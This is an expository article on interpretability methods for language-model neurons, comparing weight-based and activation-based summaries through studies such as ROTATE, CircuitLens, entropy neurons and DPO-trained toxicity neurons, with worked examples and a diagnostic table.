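WeightLens can describe a feature without a corpus or a language model as the explainer, but it needs a transcoder trained on activations from a large corpus. The transcoder also largely separates concepts that share neurons, so the results don't show that the same three steps would succeed on ordinary neurons.

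### Adding attention to activation records

For features that depend on context, Golimblevskaia and colleagues propose a second method, CircuitLens. An activation record shows where a feature fired, but often not which earlier words caused it to fire. CircuitLens calculates this from the attention heads. The contribution of an earlier token s, through one head, to a feature's input at token t is

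contribution = attention from t to s × [ (Wᵀr) · x(s) ]

where r is the feature's read vector, x(s) is the residual stream at s before the head, and W is the matrix that turns what the head reads into what it writes. The transpose Wᵀ carries the read vector back through the head, so the bracket measures how strongly s contains what the feature is looking for. The attention score comes from running the model.

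CircuitLens hides every word except those that activated the feature or contributed strongly to its activation through attention. For one feature in Gemma's layer 12, the activating words had no clear pattern. Hiding the other words showed that each one referred to something definite or already mentioned, through words such as "the", "this" or "latter". An explainer given whole passages would have had to find that pattern itself.

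A similar calculation identifies which of the next 15 generated tokens the feature influenced. For example, a feature in layer 21 fires on "on" and certain verbs, and mainly produces phrases such as "the basis of" or "based on". Finally, CircuitLens groups passages by which heads and earlier features contributed, and a language model describes each group. Features averaged 1.05 groups in layer 0 and 4.5 in layer 7, so a single description would often merge several causes.

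Golimblevskaia and colleagues applied this method to 24 million tokens, sampled across the whole range of activations, and to the strongest activations in 2.3 billion tokens. The larger corpus gave the best descriptions, but those from the smaller one were still competitive with descriptions from activation-based methods that had used the larger one, and sometimes better. Adding tokens from WeightLens made the results less sensitive to corpus size. Tracing causes through the weights can therefore partly make up for using about a hundredth of the text.

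### Splitting a neuron into vocabulary channels

ROTATE works on neurons without a transcoder. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva start from neurons that earlier researchers had linked to a single concept. These neurons have unusually high vocabulary kurtosis, with the median one ranking above 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama-2-7B and above 95% in OLMo-7B. A polysemantic neuron might therefore be a mixture of several high-kurtosis directions, which the paper calls vocabulary channels.

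To find a channel, ROTATE starts from one of the neuron's weight vectors, w, and searches for a vector v of the same length that minimises

loss = 1 − cos(v, w) − λ × log(1 + K)

Here cos(v, w) is the cosine similarity, and K is the kurtosis of v's projection through the unembedding, minus 3 so that a normal distribution gives zero. The constant λ sets how much kurtosis counts relative to closeness to the neuron.

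Suppose λ is 0.3. Leaving w unchanged, with a K of 0.5, gives a loss of −0.12. A vector with a K of 50 and a similarity of 0.6 to w gives −0.78. A vector with a K of 200 at right angles to w gives −0.59. ROTATE's loss is therefore lowest for the vector with a K of 50, which is much more concentrated on a few tokens than w but still related to it.

The search reflects w in a plane with a learned orientation. A reflection can turn w into any other vector of the same length, so only the cosine term ties a channel to its neuron.

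Repeating the search from scratch mostly finds the same channel again, so after each search ROTATE masks the tokens that stand out most in the new channel, excluding them from later kurtosis calculations. It does this up to 50 times. In one test, 20 searches with masking accounted for 78% of the weight vector's length, compared with 19% without it. ROTATE also masks "glitch tokens" from the start, because their vectors barely changed during training and have extreme lengths, which would otherwise pull the search toward them.

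For a neuron in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B, the channels separate two functions that a single top-30 list could not. The neuron activates positively on technical text about negation and plus or minus signs, and negatively on phrases such as "it wasn't until 1817". Its gate vector has one channel for "negative" and another for "until", and its input vector has similar channels that determine the sign of the activation. The neuron promotes words such as "negative" and "positive" when its activation is positive, and "wasn't", "until" and "waiting" when it is negative.

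In a sample of 20 Gemma gate vectors, 97.1% of the channels' top tokens ranked below the first 200 in the neuron's own projection, with a median rank of 122,302 out of 256,000. Avrahamy and colleagues conclude that ROTATE finds tokens that this projection would never reveal. But randomly chosen tokens would have a median rank of about 128,000, so the neuron's own vector gives a typical channel token only an average weight. Most of that token's high score must come from what the search added to w. The kurtosis calculation can't show whether such a channel belongs to the neuron, so the case for ROTATE depends on how the neuron behaves.

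### Testing the channels

Avrahamy and colleagues tested 100 neurons in each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. To test faithfulness, they had a language model write 40 sentences that matched a channel's description and 40 that didn't. The channel passed if the matching sentences activated the neuron significantly more. To test completeness, they showed a judge a passage that strongly activated the neuron, and the judge picked the best explanation from five descriptions. One described the channel most aligned with the stream at that point, and the other four came from other neurons.

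The comparison method used the sparse-autoencoder features most aligned with the neuron's gate vector as the neuron's channels. The table shows the better of two versions.

| | Llama, layer 18 | Llama, layer 22 | Gemma, layer 4 | Gemma, layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, ROTATE | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Faithfulness, autoencoder features | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Faithfulness, chance | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
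| Completeness, ROTATE | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Completeness, autoencoder features | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Completeness, chance | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

ROTATE's consistent advantage shows that the channels capture something about when neurons fire. But more than half of the channels in Gemma failed the faithfulness test, and even in the best Llama layer 29% failed. Also, the layers were chosen because token lists work relatively well there. In Llama's layer 8, faithfulness was 0.49 and completeness was 0.36.

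A simpler weight-based method did much worse. It took the top 50 tokens of the ordinary projection as one channel, the next 50 as another, and so on. On 20 Gemma neurons its faithfulness was 0.10 and its completeness 0.04, both below chance. This shows that reading further down an ordinary list doesn't work as well as separating the neuron's concepts. The first 50 tokens may still be useful, since most of the blocks come from well down the list.

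Avrahamy and colleagues tested whether the channels cause the behaviour by removing them from the weights. They assigned each of a neuron's 1,000 strongest examples to the channel most aligned with the residual stream on that example. Removing a channel from the gate vector brought the activation on its own examples close to zero and left the activation on the other examples almost unchanged. Sorting the examples by alignment accounts for some of this difference, but sorting alone would not make one channel responsible for nearly all of the activation.

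The test for write vectors used a technique called Patchscopes. It inserted the vector in place of a word in a word-repetition prompt and counted how often the model then generated the channel's top tokens. Removing a channel reduced the frequency of its own tokens by 87% to 90%, while removing a different channel raised it by 14% to 24% on average, with large variation. The model can therefore decode separate concepts from a write vector. However, the vectors had to be scaled up by up to 400 times to resemble ordinary token embeddings, so the test doesn't show how much each concept matters when the neuron writes at its normal strength.

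### ROTATE against activation-based descriptions

The most direct comparison of the two approaches used 150 neurons from layers 12, 18 and 22 of Llama-3.1-8B. For each neuron, a language model combined the descriptions of 25 gate channels and 25 input channels into one description for positive activations and another for negative ones. Avrahamy and colleagues compared these descriptions with Transluce's and with new ones made from 20 top-activating passages and the top tokens of both read vectors.

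A judge model received a passage that activated the neuron and chose the description that explained it better. The researchers ran each comparison twice, swapping the order of the descriptions, and counted it as a tie if the judge's answers differed.

ROTATE won in nearly every setting. Its largest margins over Transluce came on passages ranked between 100th and 500th by activation, where it won 63% to 69% of comparisons. Transluce built and selected its descriptions to fit the strongest activations, so one would expect them to be weakest here. Against the descriptions that combined passages with token lists, ROTATE again did best on moderate activations and on text from a different corpus. On the 100 strongest passages from the original corpus, the two were nearly tied.

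This fits what Oikarinen and Weng found in image classifiers, where a neuron's highest activations were a poor guide to its lower ones. A method that starts from the weights has no built-in bias toward the highest activations.

However, ROTATE's descriptions also depend on activating text. The decomposition uses no text, but the model that describes each channel receives up to five activating passages along with the channel's top 50 tokens. With 50 channels, a neuron's final description can draw on up to 250 passages, while the competing description uses 20. Those passages also cover different concepts because they come from different channels. Some of ROTATE's lead on moderate activations could therefore come from a larger and more varied set of examples, which an activation-based method could also collect.

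The judge's task also favours long, varied descriptions. It includes only passages on which the neuron fired, so a description is not penalised for mentioning five concepts that never activate the neuron, as long as a sixth fits the passage. This seems to matter, because many of the channels that go into a description failed the faithfulness test.

The choice of opponent is also open to question. In a preliminary comparison on 20 neurons, descriptions of negative activations won 61.8% of their contests when made from passages alone, but 47.1% when token lists were added. Avrahamy and colleagues still used the version with token lists as the opponent because it contained more evidence. For positive activations, adding the lists raised the win rate from 57.5% to 67.5%.

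The judge itself seems less of a problem. Three graduate students annotated 50 of the head-to-head comparisons without knowing which method had produced each description, and the judge agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other (0.897 against 0.885). It is therefore a reasonable replacement for human readers on this task, but human readers who saw only activating passages would have the same difficulty detecting false claims.

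A cleaner experiment would describe each neuron twice from the same 250 passages, once with the channel tokens and once without. It would then test both descriptions on passages where the neuron fires and passages where it doesn't.

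## What disagreement between weights and activations reveals

When weight-based and activation-based summaries of a neuron disagree, both may be correct, because each leaves out part of what the neuron does. If a neuron fires on tokens that its weights don't favour, attention or an earlier layer is probably responsible. If it affects the output although its output weights don't seem to favour any tokens, it may work through layer norm or later layers. The kind of disagreement narrows down what the neuron could be doing. But a faulty summary can produce the same disagreement, so each case needs a test to distinguish the two explanations.

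### A newline feature that attention switches on

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* gives the most detailed example, a transcoder feature in a one-layer model. Such a feature can be summarized in the same ways as a neuron. This one fires strongly only on newline tokens and weakly on a few other whitespace tokens. Its 50 strongest activations all fall in blocks of repeated declarations, like those at the start of a Java or C# class. It promotes newlines and other whitespace.

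The feature's largest positive input weights come from positions in the text. The newline token has one of many weak positive weights, and whitespace tokens have the most negative weights. A researcher who looked only at the largest positive weights would instead conclude that the feature detects a token's position in the text.

Turner and colleagues ruled that out by adding up the input from every route into the feature. Position information reaches the feature both directly and through attention, and the two contributions nearly cancel. Across 271 texts, each extra unit from one route came with about one unit less from the other (slope −0.993, r² = 0.912). Their sum never supplied more than about 30% of the input the feature needs to fire.

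That leaves the tokens elsewhere in the text, which reach the feature through attention. Newlines and other whitespace both attend to pieces of code such as "public" and ");", and both receive similar amounts of input this way. The negative direct weights then hold the feature down on most whitespace. With invented numbers and a threshold of 5, the arithmetic looks like this:

| Current token | Direct input | Input through attention | Total | Result |
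|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newline among declarations | 0.2 | 6 | 6.2 | Fires |
| Tab among declarations | −3 | 6 | 3 | Silent |
| Newline in a novel | 0.2 | 1 | 1.2 | Silent |

Attention detects the code, and the direct weights pick out the newline by suppressing competing tokens. The activations show what the feature detects, but not how attention and the direct weights each contribute. The list of input weights contains half of this mechanism, at the end that people rarely read. When Turner and colleagues ranked the same weights by effectiveness, the negative whitespace weights and the newline weight ranked highest.

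This model has one layer and no layer norm, so the researchers could list every input to the feature and explain it by elimination. A neuron in layer 20 has far too many inputs for that. In larger models, it is still useful to check whether a large weight's effect remains once the other routes from the same source are included.

### Telling context from a bad token list

Comparing a neuron's input weights with token embeddings gives a list of tokens that should activate it. If that list predicts the neuron's activations poorly, the neuron may still be a token detector that reads what earlier MLPs have added to a token's embedding. A table of the neuron's average activation on each token helps check this. If the table predicts the activations well, the list was wrong, and rebuilding it with embeddings taken after the first MLP may fix it. If the table also predicts them poorly, no list of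 current tokens will predict them well.

The table fails for the simile neurons that Dan Mossing found in GPT-2 XL. His colleagues at OpenAI found other neurons that depend on context, and Bills and colleagues mention a "pattern break" neuron in their contributions list. Suppose such a neuron fires on the 9 in "1, 2, 3, 9" but not on the 9 in "7, 8, 9". The token is the same in both cases, so its weight in the table can't explain the difference.

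The context a neuron responds to can be very simple. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron in GPT-2 Medium that fires almost exactly when the *previous* token contains a comma. When they repeated their automatic tests for token detectors with every label shifted by one position, they found many more neurons that respond to the previous token, mostly in layers 4 to 6. If these neurons' activations were averaged by current token, the highest values would go to whichever words tend to follow the trigger. A reader could easily invent a theme for those words, when averaging by the previous token would have identified the trigger.

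A neuron's apparent dependence on context can also be an accident of the corpus, as "An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" showed. The most direct check is to keep the current token and change the text around it. A simile neuron should fire on "like" in "she swims like a fish" but not in "she would like a fish". Reading only the top-activating passages is not enough for this test, because they contain few cases where the neuron is inactive.

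### Putting attention back into the weights

A neuron's weights can reveal something about how it responds to context. In *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, Alex Gibson calculates what the surrounding text contributes to first-layer neurons in GPT-2 Small, almost without running the model on a corpus.

The difficulty is that an attention head divides its attention among all the tokens so far. For a given current token, the share that goes to position i is approximately

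attention to i = P(i) × C(token at i) / D

where P depends only on the position, C depends only on which token is there, and D is the sum of P × C over every position. P and C come from the weights, but D changes with the whole text.

Gibson's observation is that D hardly changes for some heads. If a head spreads its attention over hundreds of positions and C varies little between tokens, D is close to an average over many words, and such averages are stable. Six heads in the first layer behave like this. Gibson measures D once for each of them, on a single calibration text, and then treats it as a constant. The combined input from the six heads becomes

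context input = sum over positions of P(i) × contribution(token at i)

with one fixed contribution per vocabulary token. The result is another input token list for the neuron, this time for words anywhere in the recent text instead of the current word.

For neuron 704, the top of the list includes "British", "favour", "Labour", "centre" and "organisation", and the bottom includes "favor", "color", "Center", "mom" and "Texas". The neuron fires in text written in Commonwealth English. It did not fire on the calibration text, so the pattern can't have come from that text. The same procedure found hundreds of neurons that respond to the surrounding text, including some for astronomy, religion and computer code.

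On 1,000 web texts, the formula's median correlation with the true contribution of the six heads was 0.95. That is a good result for one part of the neuron's input, but it doesn't measure how well the formula predicts the neuron's final activation. Gibson also chose the neurons and tested the formula with "the" as the current token throughout. The formula is less accurate on unusual text. It consistently underestimated the context input to the religion neuron on the Bible, which has an abnormal density of very common words such as "the" and "of".

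The formula covers only context that builds up gradually over many words. It adds up contributions while ignoring how the words fit together, which is enough to recognise a dialect or a topic but probably not a simile. It also depends on how GPT-2 represents position. Many current models use rotary embeddings, which means a head's preference between two tokens can change with their distance from the current word. Gibson did not extend the method to these models.

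### Long write vectors with empty output lists

The most striking disagreement on the output side occurs when a neuron changes the model's predictions even though its output token weights are nearly the same for every token. Softmax cancels anything added equally to every token's logit, so the neuron appears to do nothing when judged by its direct path alone.

Gurnee and colleagues found one of the entropy neurons mentioned earlier because they were looking at long weight vectors. Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. Weight decay penalises long vectors during training, so one that had no effect should have shrunk. The neuron, number 945 in the last layer of one copy of GPT-2 Medium, had the 15th-largest weights in the model, yet its effect on the logits varied less between tokens than that of any other neuron. When they fixed its activation at increasingly high values,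 the divisor in the final layer norm rose sharply and the predictions became less certain, but the ranking of the correct token stayed mostly the same.

Suppose three tokens have logits of 4, 2 and 0, which give probabilities of 87%, 12% and 2%. The neuron then writes in a direction that the unembedding ignores, with three times the variance of everything else in the stream. The total variance quadruples, so the standard deviation doubles and layer norm halves everything. The logits become 2, 1 and 0, and the probabilities become 67%, 24% and 9%. The neuron hasn't favored any token or changed their order, but the model is much less confident.

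This needs a direction that the unembedding ignores. Such a direction need not exist, since GPT-2 Small's unembedding turns 768 numbers into 50,257 logits and could give every direction an effect. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measures how strongly the unembedding responds to each of 768 perpendicular directions. The response drops almost to zero for the weakest dozen or so, and the entropy neurons write almost entirely in those directions.

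They also separated the layer-norm effect from the direct effect. For each neuron, they replaced the activation with its average and measured how much the model's loss changed, first letting the layer-norm divisor adjust and then holding it at its original value. For 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 Small, the two measurements hardly differed. For six entropy neurons, holding the divisor fixed removed much of the change in loss, and in some cases nearly all of it.

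Rescaling accounts for about 80% of the entropy neurons' effect in GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30% to 40% in Pythia and Gemma. Stolfo and colleagues suspect that dropout partly explains the difference. Dropout randomly zeroes parts of the network during training, which encourages the model to store information redundantly. Of two otherwise identical Pythia models, the one trained with dropout had a more pronounced set of ignored directions.

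Gurnee and colleagues warned that fixing an activation at an artificial value doesn't show that the model uses the neuron this way. They also saw some cases in which a higher activation lowered the entropy. The later experiments partly address the warning about artificial values, because the activations they replaced had occurred on ordinary web text.

### Neurons that switch off attention heads

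A neuron with an empty output list can also be one that acts on attention. Attention heads often put nearly all their attention on a marker at the start of the text. The marker is the same in every text, so the vector a head copies from it carries no information. For the median head in GPT-2 Medium, that vector is also 19.4 times shorter than the average for other tokens. A head's attention must add up to 100%, so the head can't attend to nothing, but attending to the marker effectively switches it off.

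Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that control this switch. A head decides where to attend by comparing a query vector, which it computes from the current position, with a key vector from each earlier position. The score for a neuron and a head is therefore

score = w · (Qᵀk)

where w is the neuron's write vector scaled to length 1, Q is the matrix that produces the head's queries and k is the marker's key. A positive score means that the neuron pushes the head's attention towards the marker. If a head divides its attention equally between the marker and the rest of the text, raising the marker's attention score by 2.2 changes the split to 90% and 10%. The head's useful output then falls to a fifth of what it was.

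This formula doesn't include the unembedding, so such a neuron can perform its function even if its output token list is meaningless. The connection weights between neurons would not reveal that function either, because the neuron acts on an attention head.

The score is a prediction, so the researchers tested it on the highest-scoring layer-4 neuron for one head in layer 5. They deleted the neuron's contribution from that head's input and changed nothing else. When the neuron had been active, the deletion reduced the head's attention to the marker and increased its output, as predicted. They show five more neurons that switch heads on or off. None of this measures how much the model's final prediction changes, which depends on what each head would otherwise have contributed.

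### Output lists full of rare tokens

Some output lists that look like noise have a simple explanation. Stolfo and colleagues describe token frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency.

The main example is neuron 417 in the last layer of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model. It writes against the frequency direction, so it promotes rare tokens and suppresses common ones. The top of its output list would therefore be rare but otherwise unrelated fragments. The glitch tokens that ROTATE masks can produce a similar list.

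Two tests can distinguish between the explanations. The easier one is to plot the neuron's output weights for the whole vocabulary against token frequency. The plot should show a steady slope if the neuron really tracks frequency, but not if a few outlier tokens account for the result. The stronger test, which Stolfo and colleagues ran, removes the neuron while holding the logits' component along the frequency direction constant. For five neurons in the Pythia model, holding this component constant substantially reduced the effect of removal on the loss.

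Neuron 417 also shows why a correct output list may not be enough to infer a neuron's function. It suppresses common words, but this moves the model's predictions towards the overall frequencies of words in text rather than away from them, because the model on average overpredicts common tokens. If "the" makes up 5% of a corpus and the model gives it 8% on average, lowering its logit brings the two closer. The output weights show which logits the neuron raises or lowers, but whether this brings the predictions closer to the word frequencies depends on what the model was already predicting.

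### Neurons that go quiet after preference training

Further training can leave a neuron's weights almost unchanged while its activations drop. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Lee, Bai and colleagues studied this in GPT-2 Medium using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of texts to make the preferred one more likely. Their preferred text was the less toxic one in each pair.

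Before this training, the model had MLP neurons whose output lists were full of insults and swear words. Afterwards it produced far less toxic text, but the neurons' write vectors were almost identical, so their output lists were too. The neurons fired less because small changes throughout the earlier layers had shifted the residual stream away from the region that activates them. For example, if a ReLU neuron's pre-activation was 0.8 and each of 18 earlier layers now contributes 0.05 less, the pre-activation falls to −0.1 and the neuron outputs zero, even though no single weight has changed much. Lee and colleagues could bring the toxicity back by enlarging the read vectors of a few of these neurons.

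*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2025) found that this account, in which the weights show an ability the model still has and the activations show that it no longer uses it, is incomplete. Across four models, including GPT-2 Medium and Llama-3.1-8B, reduced activation of toxic neurons accounted for only 2.5% to 24% of the training's effect. The rest came from small shifts in the activations of a great many other neurons, some of which promoted the opposite of toxic text more strongly after training.

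The first account was right about the neurons it described, but it went too far in treating the neurons that were easiest to interpret as the main cause. Changes in activation show that neurons behave differently, and copying only those neurons' new activations into the old model shows how much the difference matters.

### What full agreement supports

If the input list, the average activations, the top passages and the output list all suggest the same function, that is good evidence that the token's own embedding drives the neuron and that the neuron directly promotes the tokens on its output list. The summaries could easily have disagreed if something else were responsible.

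Agreement between weights and activations also seems to extend beyond a single training run, because neurons that activate consistently across runs often have readable weights too. Gurnee and colleagues compared separately trained copies of GPT-2 Medium. In one copy, only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) had close counterparts in the others, judging by activations alone. These neurons tended to have large weight norms and strongly negative biases, and almost all of those in later layers had output weights that clearly promoted, suppressed or divided up sets of tokens.

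Neurons whose weight-based and activation-based summaries match may not be the ones that matter most. Bills and colleagues remark that most of their well-explained neurons were "not very interesting". The summaries agree most easily when a neuron does something that a token list can express, so studying only neurons with matching summaries gives too simple a picture of the model.

Agreement also does not show that a neuron has only one function. Each list shows mainly the extremes, so all the lists may describe the same concept even if the neuron responds to several. *NeuronScope* tries to reduce this risk for activation-based summaries by breaking the activating text into small units of meaning, grouping these into separate modes and testing an explanation for each mode against the neuron's real activations. It will still miss any mode that never appears in the text it starts from.

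Gurnee and colleagues found many neurons that seemed to do the same thing, including 105 that fire on the start-of-text marker, but very few had closely matching weights. One possible explanation they give is that such neurons share a frequent feature but differ on rarer ones. If so, two neurons could have the same top-activating examples but function differently on the rest of the text.

Agreement between the two summaries doesn't establish that the model relies on the neuron. The audit by Huang and colleagues found little evidence that neurons with highly rated explanations controlled the behaviour the explanations named. Conversely, if several near-duplicate neurons do the same job, removing one may change nothing even though its description is right, so removing the whole group is a fairer test.

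### Patterns, artefacts and tests

The table lists each pattern of disagreement, its most likely meaning, and how it can mislead. The suggested functions are starting points, and a polysemantic neuron can fit several rows.

| Pattern | Likely function | Possible artefact | Deciding test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fires reliably on a token with a low input weight | Reads information that earlier layers add to the token | Raw embeddings are the wrong labels at this depth | Recompute the list with embeddings after the first MLP |
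| Fires on a token only in some texts | Detects context that attention supplies | The corpus happens to contain similar passages | Keep the token and change the surrounding text |
| Large input weight on a token that never activates it | Combines the token with other evidence | Another route cancels the weight, or it is an interference weight | Add up all the inputs at that token, then remove the weight and measure the output |
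| Long write vector, nearly uniform output weights | Changes the layer-norm divisor, an attention head or a later neuron | The unembedding can't decode this layer | Remove the neuron with the divisor free and then fixed; in earlier layers, also cut its path to individual heads and neurons |
| Output list of rare, unrelated tokens | Adjusts predictions by word frequency | Poorly trained tokens with extreme vectors | Compare all the output weights with token frequency |
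| Output list suppresses the token that activates it | Depletion: clears the current token from the stream | Wrong sign for a gated neuron | Check the four sign combinations, then remove the neuron |
| Same weights but lower activations after further training | Earlier layers now bypass the neuron | The neuron is a small part of a wider change | Copy only its new activations into the old model |
| All summaries agree | Detects a token and promotes related ones | The lists share a blind spot below the extremes | Test moderate activations on new text, then change the activation |

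### The table applied to one neuron

Neuron 2378 in the last layer of GPT-2 Small is one of the six entropy neurons that Stolfo and colleagues tested. It has a long write vector, and its output weights vary very little across the vocabulary, which puts it in the fourth row. Because it is in the last layer, no attention head or later neuron can read what it writes. Depth can't explain the disagreement either, since the unembedding applies directly to this layer's output. The remaining explanation is the layer-norm divisor, which Stolfo and colleagues confirmed for this group of neurons by testing them with the divisor free and then fixed.

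The weights show how the neuron acts but not when. To find out when, the researchers gave the model 100-token extracts from web text, each followed by an exact copy. During the repeat, a model can predict almost every word by copying, and its confidence rises steeply. The activation of neuron 2378 changed substantially at the same point. When the researchers stopped the activation from rising above its average for the first 100 tokens, the entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70%. So the neuron had been reducing the model's confidence while the model's predictions were usually right.

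They traced the trigger to induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came next. Forcing an induction head to attend only to the first token switches the head off, by the mechanism described above. Switching off one head reduced the neuron's activation considerably, and switching off three brought it close to its level before the repeat began. The neuron also belongs in the second row, because its activation depends on whether the text is repeating, whatever the current token is.

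A label such as "repeated text" would fit these results but be too narrow. In a passage about skin treatments on an ordinary web page, the neuron fired after "Mes". The model gave a high probability to "otherapy", but the writer had misspelled the word as "Mesotheraphy", and the neuron's activity reduced the resulting loss. Over a larger sample of web text, the neuron slightly increased the loss where the model's prediction was right and prevented some of the largest losses where the model gave a high probability to a wrong prediction.

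The neuron therefore guards against overconfidence, and repetition is one situation that activates it. The strongest entropy neuron in Llama 2 7B had the same effect. Limiting its activation made the model more confident, raising its loss on wrong predictions and lowering it on correct ones.
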